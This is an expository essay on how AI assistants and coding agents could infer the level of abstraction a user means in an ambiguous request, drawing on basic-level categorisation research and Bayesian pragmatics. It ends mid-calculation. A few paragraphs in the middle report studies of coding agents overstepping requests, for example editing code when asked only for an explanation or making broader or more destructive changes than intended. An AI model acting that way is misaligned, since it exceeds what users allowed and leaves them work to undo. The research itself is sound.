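# Choosing the level of abstraction a user intends when a request is ambiguous

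## How a request leaves its level open

People rarely spell out everything they mean when they ask for something. One thing they leave out is the level of abstraction, which is how specific or general a reading of the request they have in mind, from a part of a thing or a narrow kind up to a broad class. Human listeners usually infer this level without noticing. AI systems that answer questions about pictures, look up facts or edit files have to infer it too, often from only a few words. The intended level is the one the user had in mind, whatever word they used, and the problem is how a system should find it.

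Suppose a user points at the ear of a Dalmatian in a photograph and asks an assistant, "What is this?" The answers "an ear", "a Dalmatian", "a dog" and "an animal" are all defensible. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, describe "What is this?" as the most common question that people with vision impairments ask about images. *Structure and Ostension in the Interpretation of Discourse Deixis*, a study of words such as "this" and "that", credits the philosopher W. V. Quine, among others, with observing that all pointing is ambiguous, because a gesture that lands on a point also lands on every structure around that point. In this example, the user is pointing at the ear, the head and the dog at once.

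Suppose a user working on a website tells a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits the files of a software project, to "remove the header". This could mean removing one line of text at the top of a page, the whole header block on that page, with its logo and menu, or the headers on every page. Because the agent changes the files, a wrong guess leaves work to undo.

### Kinds and parts

The possible readings lie along two hierarchies. One is a taxonomy, a hierarchy of kinds, in which every Dalmatian is a dog and every dog is an animal. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines the level of abstraction within a taxonomy by inclusiveness, so a category that takes in more has a higher level. The paper distinguishes three levels. The basic level ("chair", "dog") is in the middle, and people usually use it to name things. The paper defines it as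 the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common. The subordinate level ("kitchen chair", "Dalmatian") is below it, and each category there shares most of its attributes with its neighbours. The superordinate level ("furniture", "animal") is above it, and the members of each category there have little in common.

In a part-whole hierarchy, the ear is part of the head and the head is part of the dog. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, distinguish this from a hierarchy of kinds by the sentences that express each one. A dog *is* an animal, but a dog *has* a leg. Both relations are transitive and run in one direction only, so they produce trees that are easy to confuse. Kinds inherit properties from the category above them, but parts don't necessarily inherit properties from the whole. If cars run on land, then every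 kind of car does, but it does not follow that an engine or a door does. In the photograph, "a dog" is true of the Dalmatian, though less specific than the breed, but it is false of the ear. An assistant that answers "a dog" is therefore being vague if the user wanted the breed, but is describing the wrong thing if the user wanted the ear. A click on a shirt in an image editor is ambiguous in the same way, since the user may mean the shirt or the person wearing it.

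Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, list six ways a part can relate to its whole, and the header example uses two of them. The line of text is a component of the header block, as a handle is of a cup, because it has a set place in a structured object. The headers on all the pages are members of a collection, like ships in a fleet, and need no particular arrangement. Winston and colleagues also distinguish collections, whose members are linked by proximity or a social connection, from classes, whose members are linked by similarity. "The headers on this site" therefore covers only this site, whereas "headers" as a class would also include those in the user's other projects.

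Because the hierarchies are separate, a default for one doesn't settle the other. An assistant that always used the everyday name would call the dog "a dog" and the ear "an ear", but it would still have to decide which of them the user was asking about. The experiments behind the basic level don't help with that decision, because Rosch and colleagues chose materials that left out groups of words naming only the parts of some whole, such as parts of the body or of buildings.

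A default for whole objects has the opposite gap, since it leaves the level open. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears the word "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs by. A child who assumes that new words refer to whole objects can rule out "the front half of a dog", but the word could still mean all Dalmatians, all dogs, all mammals or all animals. To settle on "dog", the child also needs a preference for the basic level, and Xu and Tenenbaum call it controversial whether children have one.

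Experiments on children also suggest that the preference for whole objects is separate from the preference for kinds. Bloom and Kelemen (1995) review both preferences in *Syntactic cues in the acquisition of collective nouns*. In one study, children who heard an adult call a dog "a dax" and then had to find "another dax" tended to pick another dog. Children who heard only "See this. Find another one" preferred something that goes with a dog, such as a bone, so the preference for kinds depended on a new word. In a different study, children showed the preference for whole objects without a new word. When asked to count the colours, parts or kinds in a display, they tended to count the objects anyway. Bloom and Kelemen accept that both preferences exist but doubt that either is a special rule for learning words, since small children also learn names like "Fred" and "water", which fit no such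 rule. These findings support separating the two choices, but they don't come from people asking an assistant about a photograph, and they leave open how a system should make either choice.

### Which level and which thing

A question leaves its level open when its possible answers differ in how specific they are. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with Europe, the Western Front or the site of a single battle. Many requests are ambiguous for other reasons. "Who is Ben Stone?" is unclear because several unrelated characters have that name, and "Who was the president?" is unclear because the speaker gave no year. All three examples come from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026).

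The last question differs from the others because its readings nest. The battlefield lies inside the Western Front and the Western Front inside Europe, so all three answers can be true together, and the more specific ones imply the more general. (This is the relation of places to areas, another of the six part-whole relations in Winston and colleagues' list.) The several Ben Stones do not contain one another, so an answer about one is of no use to someone who meant another, and no answer is halfway between them. An open level is therefore an ambiguity among nested readings, such as parts within wholes, members within collections or kinds within broader kinds.

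Research on ambiguous questions about images has mostly dealt with questions that could refer to any of several separate things. Chen and colleagues built a set of 5,500 questions about images, 2,437 of them ambiguous, and marked every region of the image that each question could refer to. They then examined 265 of the ambiguous questions by hand to find the reason for the ambiguity. In 61.5 percent, the image showed several things of the same category, as when someone asks what is next to the mirror and there are two mirrors. In another 31 percent, it showed several things of different categories. Questions that could refer to different parts of a single object appeared only among the rare remaining cases.

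Open levels may be more common than this suggests. Chen and colleagues also paired 626 photographs of a single foreground object with variants of "What is this?" and classed every pair as unambiguous. By their criterion, the question would be clear for a photograph of a lone Dalmatian because it concerns one region of the image, but the user may be asking about the breed, the animal or the ear.

### Unsaid, undecided or unrecognised

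A vague answer or a hesitant system can have quite different causes, and people often run them together.

Often the user has a definite level in mind but has not stated it. One reason, according to *Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025), a study of search queries, is that people want to avoid the effort of typing. The intended level can be more specific or more general than the wording. In one of the paper's examples, a user who searches for "mirror effect in small room" may want to know something narrower, such as where to put the mirror, or may want general advice on decorating small rooms. The paper labels the corresponding moves "specify" and "generalize", and notes that researchers have studied "generalize" much less.

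Sometimes the user has not yet settled on a level. The user who wants the header gone may dislike how one page looks and may never have thought about the others. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) notes that in many exchanges neither the system nor, possibly, the user knows what the user intends, yet existing systems tend to settle on one interpretation and act on it. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds a formal model of such users, who begin with a general direction that becomes concrete only when the assistant shows them relevant options. For simplicity, the model assumes that users can discover only wishes they were already disposed to have and that they never go back on one, though real users do change their minds. The model still fits these cases, where the system cannot infer the user's choice because the user has not made one, and where the options it shows will influence that choice.

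In other cases the user's intention is not the trouble at all. The system cannot tell what the object is, and it retreats to a general label because that label is safer. Say the photograph is blurred, and the assistant puts the chance of a Dalmatian at 55 percent, of some other spotted dog at 40 percent and of a spotted calf at 5 percent. Then "a dog" is right with probability 0.95 and "an animal" with probability 1. This follows from the structure of a taxonomy:

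P(animal) ≥ P(dog) ≥ P(Dalmatian)

A broader category can never be less probable than a narrower one inside it, as Rosch and colleagues also point out. A system optimised only for correctness will therefore tend towards broader categories, whatever the user wanted to know. Its answer of "animal" looks the same as one from a system that recognised the breed and judged that the user wanted the broad class. A sharper photograph would settle what the object is, and asking "Do you want the breed?" would settle the intended level, but neither can replace the other.

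In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers why ten people had given differing answers to each of about 45,000 questions about images. The workers could choose granularity, as when one person answers "plane" and another "Boeing", or other reasons such as an ambiguous question, a poor image or a difficult question. For 72.9 percent of questions, at least two of the five workers chose granularity. On the study's measure of how strongly one reason predicts another, granularity scored 0 with both poor images and difficulty, but 82 to 85 percent with ambiguous questions. So when people name the same thing at different levels, bad pictures do not seem to be the main cause. The answerers were all human, however, and a model may well fall back on general labels where people do not.

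A system can also miss readings because it lacks knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings a question actually has from those a particular model can tell apart and answer. For example, a model that knows of only one *Jungle Book* film can't see that a question about "The Jungle Book" could refer to either of two. Likewise, a coding agent that has opened a single file may not know that other pages have headers, and so may not notice that a request about the header leaves its level open.

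### Too narrow and too broad

A system that picks the wrong level can make a too-narrow error, doing less than the user meant, or a too-broad error, doing more. Deleting one line of text when the user wanted the whole block gone is too narrow, and removing the header from every page when the user meant only one is too broad. Websites often generate all their headers from one shared template, so a small edit in the wrong file can cause a too-broad error. The same terms apply to how a system interprets a question. "An ear" is too narrow an answer for someone who was asking about the dog, and "an animal" is too broad for someone who wanted the breed.

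Both differ from acting on the wrong object, such as deleting the footer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) makes this distinction in a test of coding agents on underspecified instructions for deploying and running software. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. These runs involved changes to unintended objects, actions with a broader or more destructive scope, or both, so the rate of too-broad errors alone may be lower.

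Agents also interpret requests too broadly in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes agents that treat a request for an explanation as permission to change the code, or add unwanted infrastructure to a small task. Developers took over the work themselves in 13.33 percent of overreach episodes, the highest share for any type of failure in the analysis. The paper suggests this is probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what the agent should put back.

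Too-narrow errors are harder to count. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, has a category for unrequested changes. But its category for failing to follow instructions includes both agents that leave out details and agents that edit too much, so the total does not show how often agents did too little.

### Four policies

A system can default to the everyday level and call the thing in the photograph "a dog". It can also infer the level from context, such as the earlier conversation or the file the user has open. Either way it normally commits, which means it acts on one reading without asking about the others or showing them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that language models often do this. A system can instead ask the user a clarifying question before the work begins to find out which reading is right, such as "Only on this page, or on all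 of them?" Or it can give a several-readings answer, which is one response with a result for each of two or more labelled readings, such as "The part under your finger is an ear; the whole animal is a Dalmatian."

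## The case for taking the everyday level as the default

An assistant that defaults to the everyday level assumes that a user is thinking at the basic level unless something indicates otherwise. It calls the animal in the photograph "a dog", and it takes a request for pictures of dogs to cover dogs in general. It chooses a level immediately, without needing to know anything about the user. Most of the evidence for this policy comes from the 1976 paper by Rosch and colleagues, which reports twelve experiments on how people describe, recognise, sort and name things at different levels.

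### Why the middle level carries the most information

According to Rosch and colleagues, the basic level is a compromise between two conflicting things people want from a category. Narrow categories let people predict more. Someone who knows that a dog is a Dalmatian also knows roughly how big it is and what its coat looks like. Broad categories save effort, because people can ignore differences that don't matter for what they are doing.

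Rosch and colleagues express this compromise with a measure called cue validity. The validity of a cue x for a category y is the probability that something belongs to y, given that it has x:

validity of x for y = P(y | x)

The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of these values over the attributes all its members share. Suppose the world contains only eight animals: two Dalmatians, two poodles and four cats. All eight breathe. The dogs bark, fetch sticks and wag their tails when pleased, and only the Dalmatians have black spots. The sums are as follows, with a dash for any attribute that not all members of the category share.

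| Attribute | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Dalmatian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Barks | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fetches sticks | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wags its tail when pleased | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Has black spots | – | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **3.5** | **2.75** |

"Animal" has a low total because animals have little in common. "Dalmatian" has more attributes than "dog" but a lower total, because Dalmatians share most of those attributes with poodles. If you hear a bark, you know the animal is a dog, but there is an even chance that it is a Dalmatian.

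The peak in the middle depends on leaving out the attributes marked with a dash. If the sum included every attribute that any member has, "animal" would score 5, "dog" 4.5 and "Dalmatian" 2.75. The broadest category would always come first, since every dog is also an animal. Rosch and colleagues accept this in a footnote and explain that the cue validity of a category is not a probability and can exceed 1. It measures how well the shared features of a category set it apart. A system that maximises cue validity will therefore choose "dog", while one that maximises its chance of being correct will tend towards "animal".

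To test whether real categories behave like this, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of object, with 20 students for each name. They kept the attributes that at least six students had listed, and seven judges then corrected the lists. No attributes remained for furniture in general. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7.0 attributes each, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged 7.8. For tools, the same three levels had 3, 8.7 and 9.2. Moving from the general category to the basic level therefore adds most of the attributes, and moving to a narrower kind adds few.

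The same pattern appeared when other students described the movements they make when using each object. They agreed on 2 movements for tools in general, about 19 for a hammer, saw or screwdriver, and 18 for particular types of these. It also appeared with shapes. When the researchers averaged the outlines of two objects from the same basic category, such as two chairs, students named the object correctly 78 percent of the time. They did no better than chance at recognising "furniture" or "clothing" from the averaged outline of two different kinds of object, unless they could still make out one of the originals.

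### Recognising, sorting and naming

If the basic level is the most informative, people should find it the easiest to use. To test this, Rosch and colleagues had 45 students listen to a name and, half a second later, look at a photograph. The students pressed one key if the name fitted and another if it did not. Each student heard names at only one level. When the name fitted, they responded in an average of 535 milliseconds for basic names such as "chair", 591 for superordinate names such as "furniture" and 659 for subordinate names such as "living-room chair".

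The wrong names in this experiment were always far off, such as a kind of apple for a picture of a chair, so students who heard "living-room chair" never had to tell it from a kitchen chair. They were still the slowest. Subordinate names are also longer and rarer, which might have slowed people down. But Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, cite experiments with invented categories in which the basic level kept its advantage after the researchers controlled for these differences.

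Basic names also helped people find things. In another experiment, 80 students saw a card for a fifth of a second, through a patterned screen that hid much of it, and said which side an object was on. Those who heard the object's basic name beforehand were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those who heard no name. Subordinate names did about as well as basic ones, at 88 percent. Superordinate names gave no help, with a score of 69 percent. Rosch and colleagues conclude that "chair" is general but still calls up a usable picture, whereas "furniture" does not.

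Young children can group things at the basic level before they can do so reliably at the superordinate level. In one study, three-year-olds looked at sets of three photographs and picked the two that showed the same kind of thing. When the matching pair came from one basic category, such as two cats alongside a car, the children were right 99 percent of the time. When the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a car and a train alongside a cat, they were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Four-year-olds scored 100 percent on the basic pairs and 96 percent on the superordinate pairs. The three-year-olds could name only 65 percent of the basic pairs, so they were not just matching words they knew.

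The most direct evidence for an assistant's default comes from free naming. Ninety students wrote down names for pictures of 54 objects, with ten students naming each object. The pictures came in packets, of which there were three versions. In the first, superordinate names would have been enough to tell the pictures apart. The second required basic names, and the third required subordinate names because it included pairs such as two types of chair.

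| Packet | Superordinate names | Basic names | Subordinate names | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate name is enough | 0 | 532 | 5 | 2 |
| Basic name needed | 0 | 533 | 4 | 2 |
| Subordinate name needed | 1 | 530 | 5 | 4 |

Students used the basic name in 1,595 of 1,618 answers, or 98.6 percent, and the packet made almost no difference. Not knowing the other names doesn't explain this, since a separate group made no mistakes with the superordinate names and few with the subordinate ones, apart from some of the trees and fish. Word frequency doesn't explain it either, since the superordinate word was more common in written English than the basic one in nine of the fifteen cases the researchers could compare.

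Nobody had to pick out a picture from the names these students wrote, though, so it didn't matter if a name fitted two chairs. The counts are a good guide to the everyday name for a thing, but a weaker guide to what people say when they need to be understood.

Names above or below the everyday level can also carry extra meaning. Tversky and Hemenway point out that "Put out the dog" is an ordinary request, whereas "Put out the animal" conveys something more. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, observes that a story full of subordinate names sounds like satire or snobbery, and quotes a book reviewer who mocks a novel's brand-name snobbery by naming the brands of everyday belongings, from pencils to a kitchen trash can. An assistant that called every dog by its breed and every chair by its style might sound strange even if it were accurate.

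### Parts and whole objects

Tversky and Hemenway suggest that the parts of objects explain why so many measures favour the same level. Using the attribute lists collected by Rosch's group, they separated parts, such as the seat of a chair, from other attributes, such as being comfortable. Parts made up 20 percent of the attributes of superordinate categories, 64 percent at the basic level and 60 percent at the subordinate level. In further studies, they found that different basic categories, such as chairs and lamps, tend to differ in their parts, while narrower kinds within one basic category, such as kitchen chairs and living-room chairs, tend to have the same parts and differ in other ways.

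On this account, parts matter because they connect how a thing looks with what people do with it. A handle, for example, has a recognisable shape and is where people hold the object. If parts determine both an object's outline and the movements people make with it, then similar shapes, similar movements and quick recognition should all appear at the level where objects start to share parts.

This explains why people choose "dog" over "animal", but not why they would choose "dog" over "ear". The default also needs a second preference, which psychologists who study how children learn words call the whole-object assumption. A child who hears a new word while an adult points at something tends to take the word as a name for the whole thing rather than for a part, its colour or its material. The counting study that Bloom and Kelemen describe suggests that this preference does not depend on hearing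 a new word.

The naming experiment fits this preference. Only 8 of the 1,618 answers fell outside the three levels, so the students almost always named the whole object. But each picture showed one object to name, and nobody pointed at a part of it. The experiment therefore supports defaulting to the whole object when a user asks about a photograph as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence for what a user means when pointing at the ear.

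The default is weaker still when the user wants something done. Tversky and Hemenway argue that when people act on objects, they mostly act on the parts. For example, people sit on the seat of a chair, and remove a banana's peel and eat the pulp. A user who points at a dog's ear and asks an image editor to "make this darker" may well mean the ear, even if the same user would call the picture "a dog".

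Users are also more likely to mean some parts than others. When students rated how good an example each part was, they broadly agreed, and for seven of the twelve objects analysed, other people listed the higher-rated parts more often. The seat was rated the best part of a chair and the blade the best part of a saw. An assistant could use such ratings to refine its default and assume the user means the whole object unless they point at a part that people readily treat as a separate thing. An ear would probably qualify, unlike a patch of fur. None of these studies tested such a rule.

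### A default inside a program

Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, built a preference for the basic level into a working program. Its task is the opposite of an assistant's when interpreting a request. The program starts with a chosen object and has to find a description that lets the user pick it out from the others in view.

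Dale and Reiter start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so they look for a reason when a speaker does not. If only one dog is present and someone says "Look at the pit bull", the listener may conclude that the breed matters, perhaps because the dog is dangerous. "Look at the dog" would not suggest this. Dale and Reiter therefore add a maxim that speakers should use basic-level and other preferred words whenever possible.

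Their program goes through a list of attributes in a fixed order, such as type, colour and size. For each attribute, it takes these steps:

1. It starts from the basic-level value, which for the type of a Dalmatian is "dog".
2. It tries more specific values that the user can recognise, such as "Dalmatian". It switches to one only if that value rules out more of the other objects.
3. It adds the chosen value to the description if the value rules out at least one object that is still in play.
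4. It stops when no other object fits the description. If it has not used a type by then, it adds the basic-level one.

Suppose the program has to pick out a Dalmatian next to a poodle and a cat. "Dog" rules out only the cat, but "Dalmatian" rules out the poodle as well, so the program uses "the Dalmatian", provided the user can tell the breeds apart. If the only other animal is a cat, "Dalmatian" rules out no more than "dog" does, so the program uses "the dog". If the other animals are a cat and a larger Dalmatian, the breed again adds nothing, so the program keeps "dog" and looks for a difference in colour or size. It might end up with "the small dog".

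In this design, the program starts at the basic level and becomes more specific only when that helps the listener. It never tries a name broader than the basic one. It also takes little computation, because it never goes back on a choice and so doesn't search for the shortest possible description. That search can mean checking more than 6,000 candidates when an object has 20 known properties and the description needs four of them.

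Dale and Reiter themselves point out a limit to the argument from hints. In experiments, people often include words they don't need, such as "white" in "the white bird" when there is only one bird. Listeners who hear such phrases all the time presumably don't look for a reason behind each one. An assistant that says "a Dalmatian" where "a dog" would do may therefore mislead people less often than the pit bull example suggests.

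### Where the everyday level moves

The basic level depends partly on a person's expertise. One student in the original study had been an airplane mechanic and listed far more attributes for airplanes than the others did. He also pictured airplanes from below, with the engines visible, while most people pictured the top or side. Rosch and colleagues suggested that a taxonomy might have a second, more specific basic level for experts.

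Tanaka and Taylor tested this with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience. When the experts listed attributes in their own field, they added almost as many new ones for particular breeds or species as for "dog" or "bird". Outside their field they added far fewer, which is the usual pattern. In the invented example of the eight animals, if a breeder knows two more features that only Dalmatians have, the total for "Dalmatian" rises from 2.75 to 4.75 and passes the 3.5 for "dog".

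In a second experiment, the experts named pictures as quickly as they could. Four dogs and four birds appeared among 78 pictures of other things. The experts used the subordinate name, such as "beagle" or "robin", 57 percent of the time in their own field and 21 percent of the time outside it. In a third experiment, they confirmed subordinate names in their field as quickly as basic ones. *Effects of Varying Levels of Expertise on the Basic Level of Categorization* (Johnson and Mervis, 1997) reports a similar shift in people who knew a lot about songbirds, although the basic level remained privileged for them.

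The type of expertise also mattered. Bird experts used the subordinate name for 74 percent of the birds, but dog experts used it for only 40 percent of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest this is because birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, while dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two breeds. So an assistant shouldn't switch to breed names just because it learns its user breeds dogs. It would need to know what the user does with the knowledge, and its choice would still be a guess.

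Experts' answers outside their own fields also suggest that the default is weaker than the original counts imply. Bird experts naming dogs, and dog experts naming birds, used a subordinate name about a fifth of the time, while the students in the 1976 naming study did so in 14 of 1,618 answers (less than 1 percent). The choice of pictures may explain much of the gap. "Beagle" and "robin" are short, familiar words, but many subordinate names in the 1976 naming study, which included no dogs, were phrases such as "cross-cutting hand saw". If short names are the reason, the default is weakest for things like dogs, where many people know a short, familiar name for the narrower kind.

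Rosch and colleagues predicted the wrong level for living things. Anthropologists had found that people in many societies treat kinds such as oak and maple as the natural units, so the researchers expected "oak", "trout" and "eagle" to behave like "chair". But after judges corrected their students' lists, the lists had 14 attributes for birds in general and only 16 for particular kinds such as eagles. Most of the attributes already applied at the level of "bird", so "bird", "fish" and "tree" were the basic level for these students.

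The authors thought the most likely reason was that city dwellers no longer know how an oak differs from a maple. They also considered that the anthropologists might be wrong, since some oaks resemble maples in their leaves and overall shape. In either case, a system can't take the basic level from a scientific classification. English speakers commonly use "dog" for one animal and "bird" for another, although "bird" covers far more species. A system that defaults to the basic level therefore needs a list of the everyday names its users use. Dale and Reiter allow for this by letting the basic-level name differ from user to user.

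Unusual members of a category also complicate the default. Rosch and colleagues predicted that people would recognise something like a flamingo as a flamingo before they recognised it as a bird. Tanaka and Taylor report that Murphy and Brownell (1985) later confirmed this, and that people shown a picture of a penguin are faster to confirm "penguin" than "bird". So the everyday answer for a penguin is probably "a penguin", even though for a robin it is "a bird".

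Other experiments challenge the claim that people recognise things at the basic level first. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, flashed photographs very briefly and found that people could detect an animal faster than a bird or a dog. The students in the 1976 study could look at each picture until they answered, so the two results are compatible. People may be able to tell that something is an animal before they can tell what kind. This weakens the basic level as an account of how seeing works, but it doesn't change what people call things once they have seen them properly, which matters more for an assistant's default.

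Experiments have also cast doubt on the explanation by parts. In *Parts in object concepts*, Murphy (1991) taught people invented categories of coloured patterns that were all roughly rectangular and had almost no parts. The patterns differed in colour, size, edge and texture, and most of these differences distinguished the middle-level categories. People still recognised the middle level fastest. A later experiment used drawings of invented tools whose parts differed at the middle level, but each of the broadest categories had its own colour scheme, size and texture. The middle level lost its advantage. People took 854 milliseconds for the broadest categories, 881 for the middle ones and 1,072 for the narrowest, and the difference between the first two could be due to chance.

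Murphy concludes that shared parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. People seem to favour whichever level has the most distinguishing information, and parts matter for real objects because they provide much of that information. This supports using the everyday level as a default beyond physical objects. Murphy mentions studies that found a basic level for events, personality types and computer programs, so there may well be one for the elements of a website. But the level can change when the distinguishing features change. If all the headers in a project look alike and differ sharply from everything else, "header" may be the natural unit, while in another project people may think in terms of "banner" and "menu".

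### What the word leaves open

A more basic problem is that the experiments show how people name and recognise things, while a default for requests has to predict what people want. This problem remains even if an assistant knows the everyday name of everything. In the naming experiment, each student who wrote "chair" was looking at a particular kitchen or living-room chair. So when a user says "chair", the word does little to show whether they mean that particular chair, kitchen chairs or chairs in general.

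Dale and Reiter's program uses "the dog" to refer to one particular Dalmatian because "dog" is enough to identify it. If an assistant asked to "remove the dog" took the everyday word to mean dogs as a class, it would interpret the request too broadly and delete every dog in the picture. Returning poodles in response to "find me more dogs like this" could also be too broad, since the user may have said "dog" out of habit while wanting only Dalmatians.

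Rosch recognised that the basic level suits most situations but not all. Someone shopping for a chair in a furniture store will think and talk about narrower kinds of chair. When an experiment provides no situation, people presumably imagine a normal one, which the basic level fits. On this view, defaulting to the basic level means guessing that the context is normal. The default should work best for ordinary requests and worst in specialised settings, where everyone present already takes the basic category for granted.

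The level can also change between a task and its steps. Rosch asked students in a seminar to list what they had done during a day, and looked at which object names went with each event. Whole activities usually went with superordinate words, such as "clothes" for getting dressed or "kitchen utensils" for making breakfast. The steps went with basic words, such as "trousers" and "shoes". This was only a pilot study, but it suggests that a user who asks an assistant to plan a whole activity may be thinking more broadly than one who asks for help with a single step.

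The everyday level is also harder to justify as the default when the user asks a question. If people recognise a dog as a dog in about half a second, then a sighted user who points at one in a picture and asks "What is this?" probably knows that already. The question makes more sense if the user wants the breed, or the name of the part under their finger. The everyday name, which most people would give, is most useful to someone who cannot see the picture or has never come across that kind of thing before, and is often the least useful answer for everyone else.

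## The case for inferring the level from context and examples

A default assigns the same level to the same words, whoever uses them. The alternative is to infer the level for each request from the user's wording, the situation and any examples the user gives. On this view, "dog" can mean one thing from a breeder and another from someone making a children's poster.

Bayes' rule gives this view its mathematical form. A system starts with a prior, which is how probable it considers each reading before it looks at the evidence. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is how probable the user's actual words or examples would be if that reading were the right one. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

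P(reading | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | reading) × P(reading)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior still favours the everyday, or basic, level, but strong enough evidence can outweigh it. The likelihoods are harder to work out because they require an account of how people choose their words and examples.

### Reasoning back from the word

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, is an account of how people choose words. It describes a speaker and a listener who each reason about the other. Suppose a photograph shows a Dalmatian and a mongrel, and a user asks an image editor to "remove the dog". The user could call the first animal "the Dalmatian" or "the dog", but has only "the dog" for the second. The model then works in three steps:

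1. A literal listener takes words at face value and divides the probability equally among the objects they fit. "The Dalmatian" leaves no doubt, while "the dog" gives each animal a probability of 1/2.
2. A speaker thinks about this literal listener and favours words that would lead the listener to the right object. For the Dalmatian, "the Dalmatian" scores 1 and "the dog" scores 1/2, so the speaker uses them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. For the mongrel, the speaker always says "the dog".
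3. A pragmatic listener hears "the dog" and reasons back to what the speaker meant. The phrase has a likelihood of 1/3 if the speaker meant the Dalmatian and 1 if the speaker meant the mongrel. If both animals were equally probable at the start, the mongrel now has a probability of 3/4.

The literal listener cannot choose between the animals. The pragmatic listener can, because someone who meant the Dalmatian would probably have said so.

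The full formula for the speaker, in the version that Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) use in *When redundancy is useful*, also takes the effort of producing a word into account:

P(word | object) ∝ exp(a × ln P_literal(object | word) − b × cost(word))

Here *a* is how hard the speaker tries to be informative, and *b* is how much the speaker avoids words that take more effort, such as long ones. The example above sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0. If *a* is 2, the speaker is more likely to say "the Dalmatian" when they mean the Dalmatian, and the probability of the mongrel rises to 5/6.

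The same reasoning applies to different readings of a request. A user who tells a coding agent to "remove the header" could have said "remove the headers" or added "everywhere". Suppose the agent starts with a 60 percent probability that the user means one page and a 40 percent probability that they mean all pages. Suppose also that people use the bare phrase 70 percent of the time when they mean one page and 20 percent when they mean all pages. The probability of the one-page reading is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.08), or 84 percent.

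Now suppose the agent opens the project and finds that one shared template produces every header. People who work on such a site may well say "the header" when they mean all of them. If they do so 60 percent of the time instead of 20, the probability that the user means the header on just one page falls to 64 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same words can support different readings in different projects, so an agent may need to look at the files before it interprets the request. What it should do at 64 percent depends on how serious a mistake would be.

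### How people choose a level when someone has to understand them

The third experiment by Degen and colleagues included a listener, unlike the naming study by Rosch and colleagues, in which nobody had to find an object from the names the students wrote. Fifty-eight pairs of people played an online game in which one player typed a description of a target picture and the other had to pick it out from three pictures. The targets were 36 objects from nine everyday categories, including dogs, cars and shirts.

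The researchers varied the other two pictures. A Dalmatian might appear with a greyhound and a squirrel, so that "dog" did not single it out. It might also appear with other animals but no other dog, or with unrelated things such as a shirt and a cookie, in which case even "animal" would have been enough. After removing descriptions they could not classify, the researchers had 1,872 trials.

Players used superordinate words such as "animal" in fewer than 2 percent of these trials. They preferred the subordinate word only when another member of the same basic category was in view. Even then, they used a basic-level word 28 percent of the time, either alone, as in "dog" (6 percent), or with a modifier, as in "spotted dog" (22 percent).

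Players therefore adjusted the level to what the listener needed, and they did so gradually. "Dog" was enough whether the other pictures showed different animals or unrelated objects, but players used subordinate words more often when the pictures showed different animals. They also used short subordinate names, such as "pug", more readily than long ones, such as "chihuahua".

To explain these choices, Degen and colleagues changed the model so that a word can fit an object to a greater or lesser degree, instead of being simply true or false of it. They took the degrees from people's ratings of how typical each object was of the category named. A panda, for example, scored 0.98 as a "panda bear" but only 0.75 as a "bear". This explains why people often use the narrower name for an unusual member of a category, such as a penguin.

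It also explains why a bare "dog" can work when two dogs are present. Suppose "dog" fits a German Shepherd at 0.9 and a greyhound at 0.6. A literal listener who hears "dog" will choose the German Shepherd with probability 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 percent. Some of the bare basic-level words in the experiment worked this way, so the speakers weren't necessarily being careless.

The revised model predicted the proportions of each kind of word well, with a correlation of 0.86 across individual targets and contexts and 0.95 after averaging over targets, though it predicted somewhat too many subordinate words. It also reproduced people's avoidance of words like "animal" without a special rule favouring the basic level. People had rated the pictures as less typical of the superordinate words, and those words also tended to take more effort to produce. This supports inference, because some of what looks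 like a fixed preference for everyday names may come from people weighing how well a word will work against the effort of using it.

### What a listener can learn from a bare "dog"

The results of the game can supply one of the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. Suppose a system has to decide whether a user who says "dog" needs it to distinguish between kinds of dog.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
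|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bare basic-level word when a narrower one is needed | 0.06 | Measured in the game |
| Probability of a bare basic-level word when the basic level is enough | 0.70 | Assumed; Degen and colleagues report a clear preference |
| Prior probability that a narrower level is needed | 0.50 | Assumed |

The probability that the user needs a narrower level is then

(0.06 × 0.5) / (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.08

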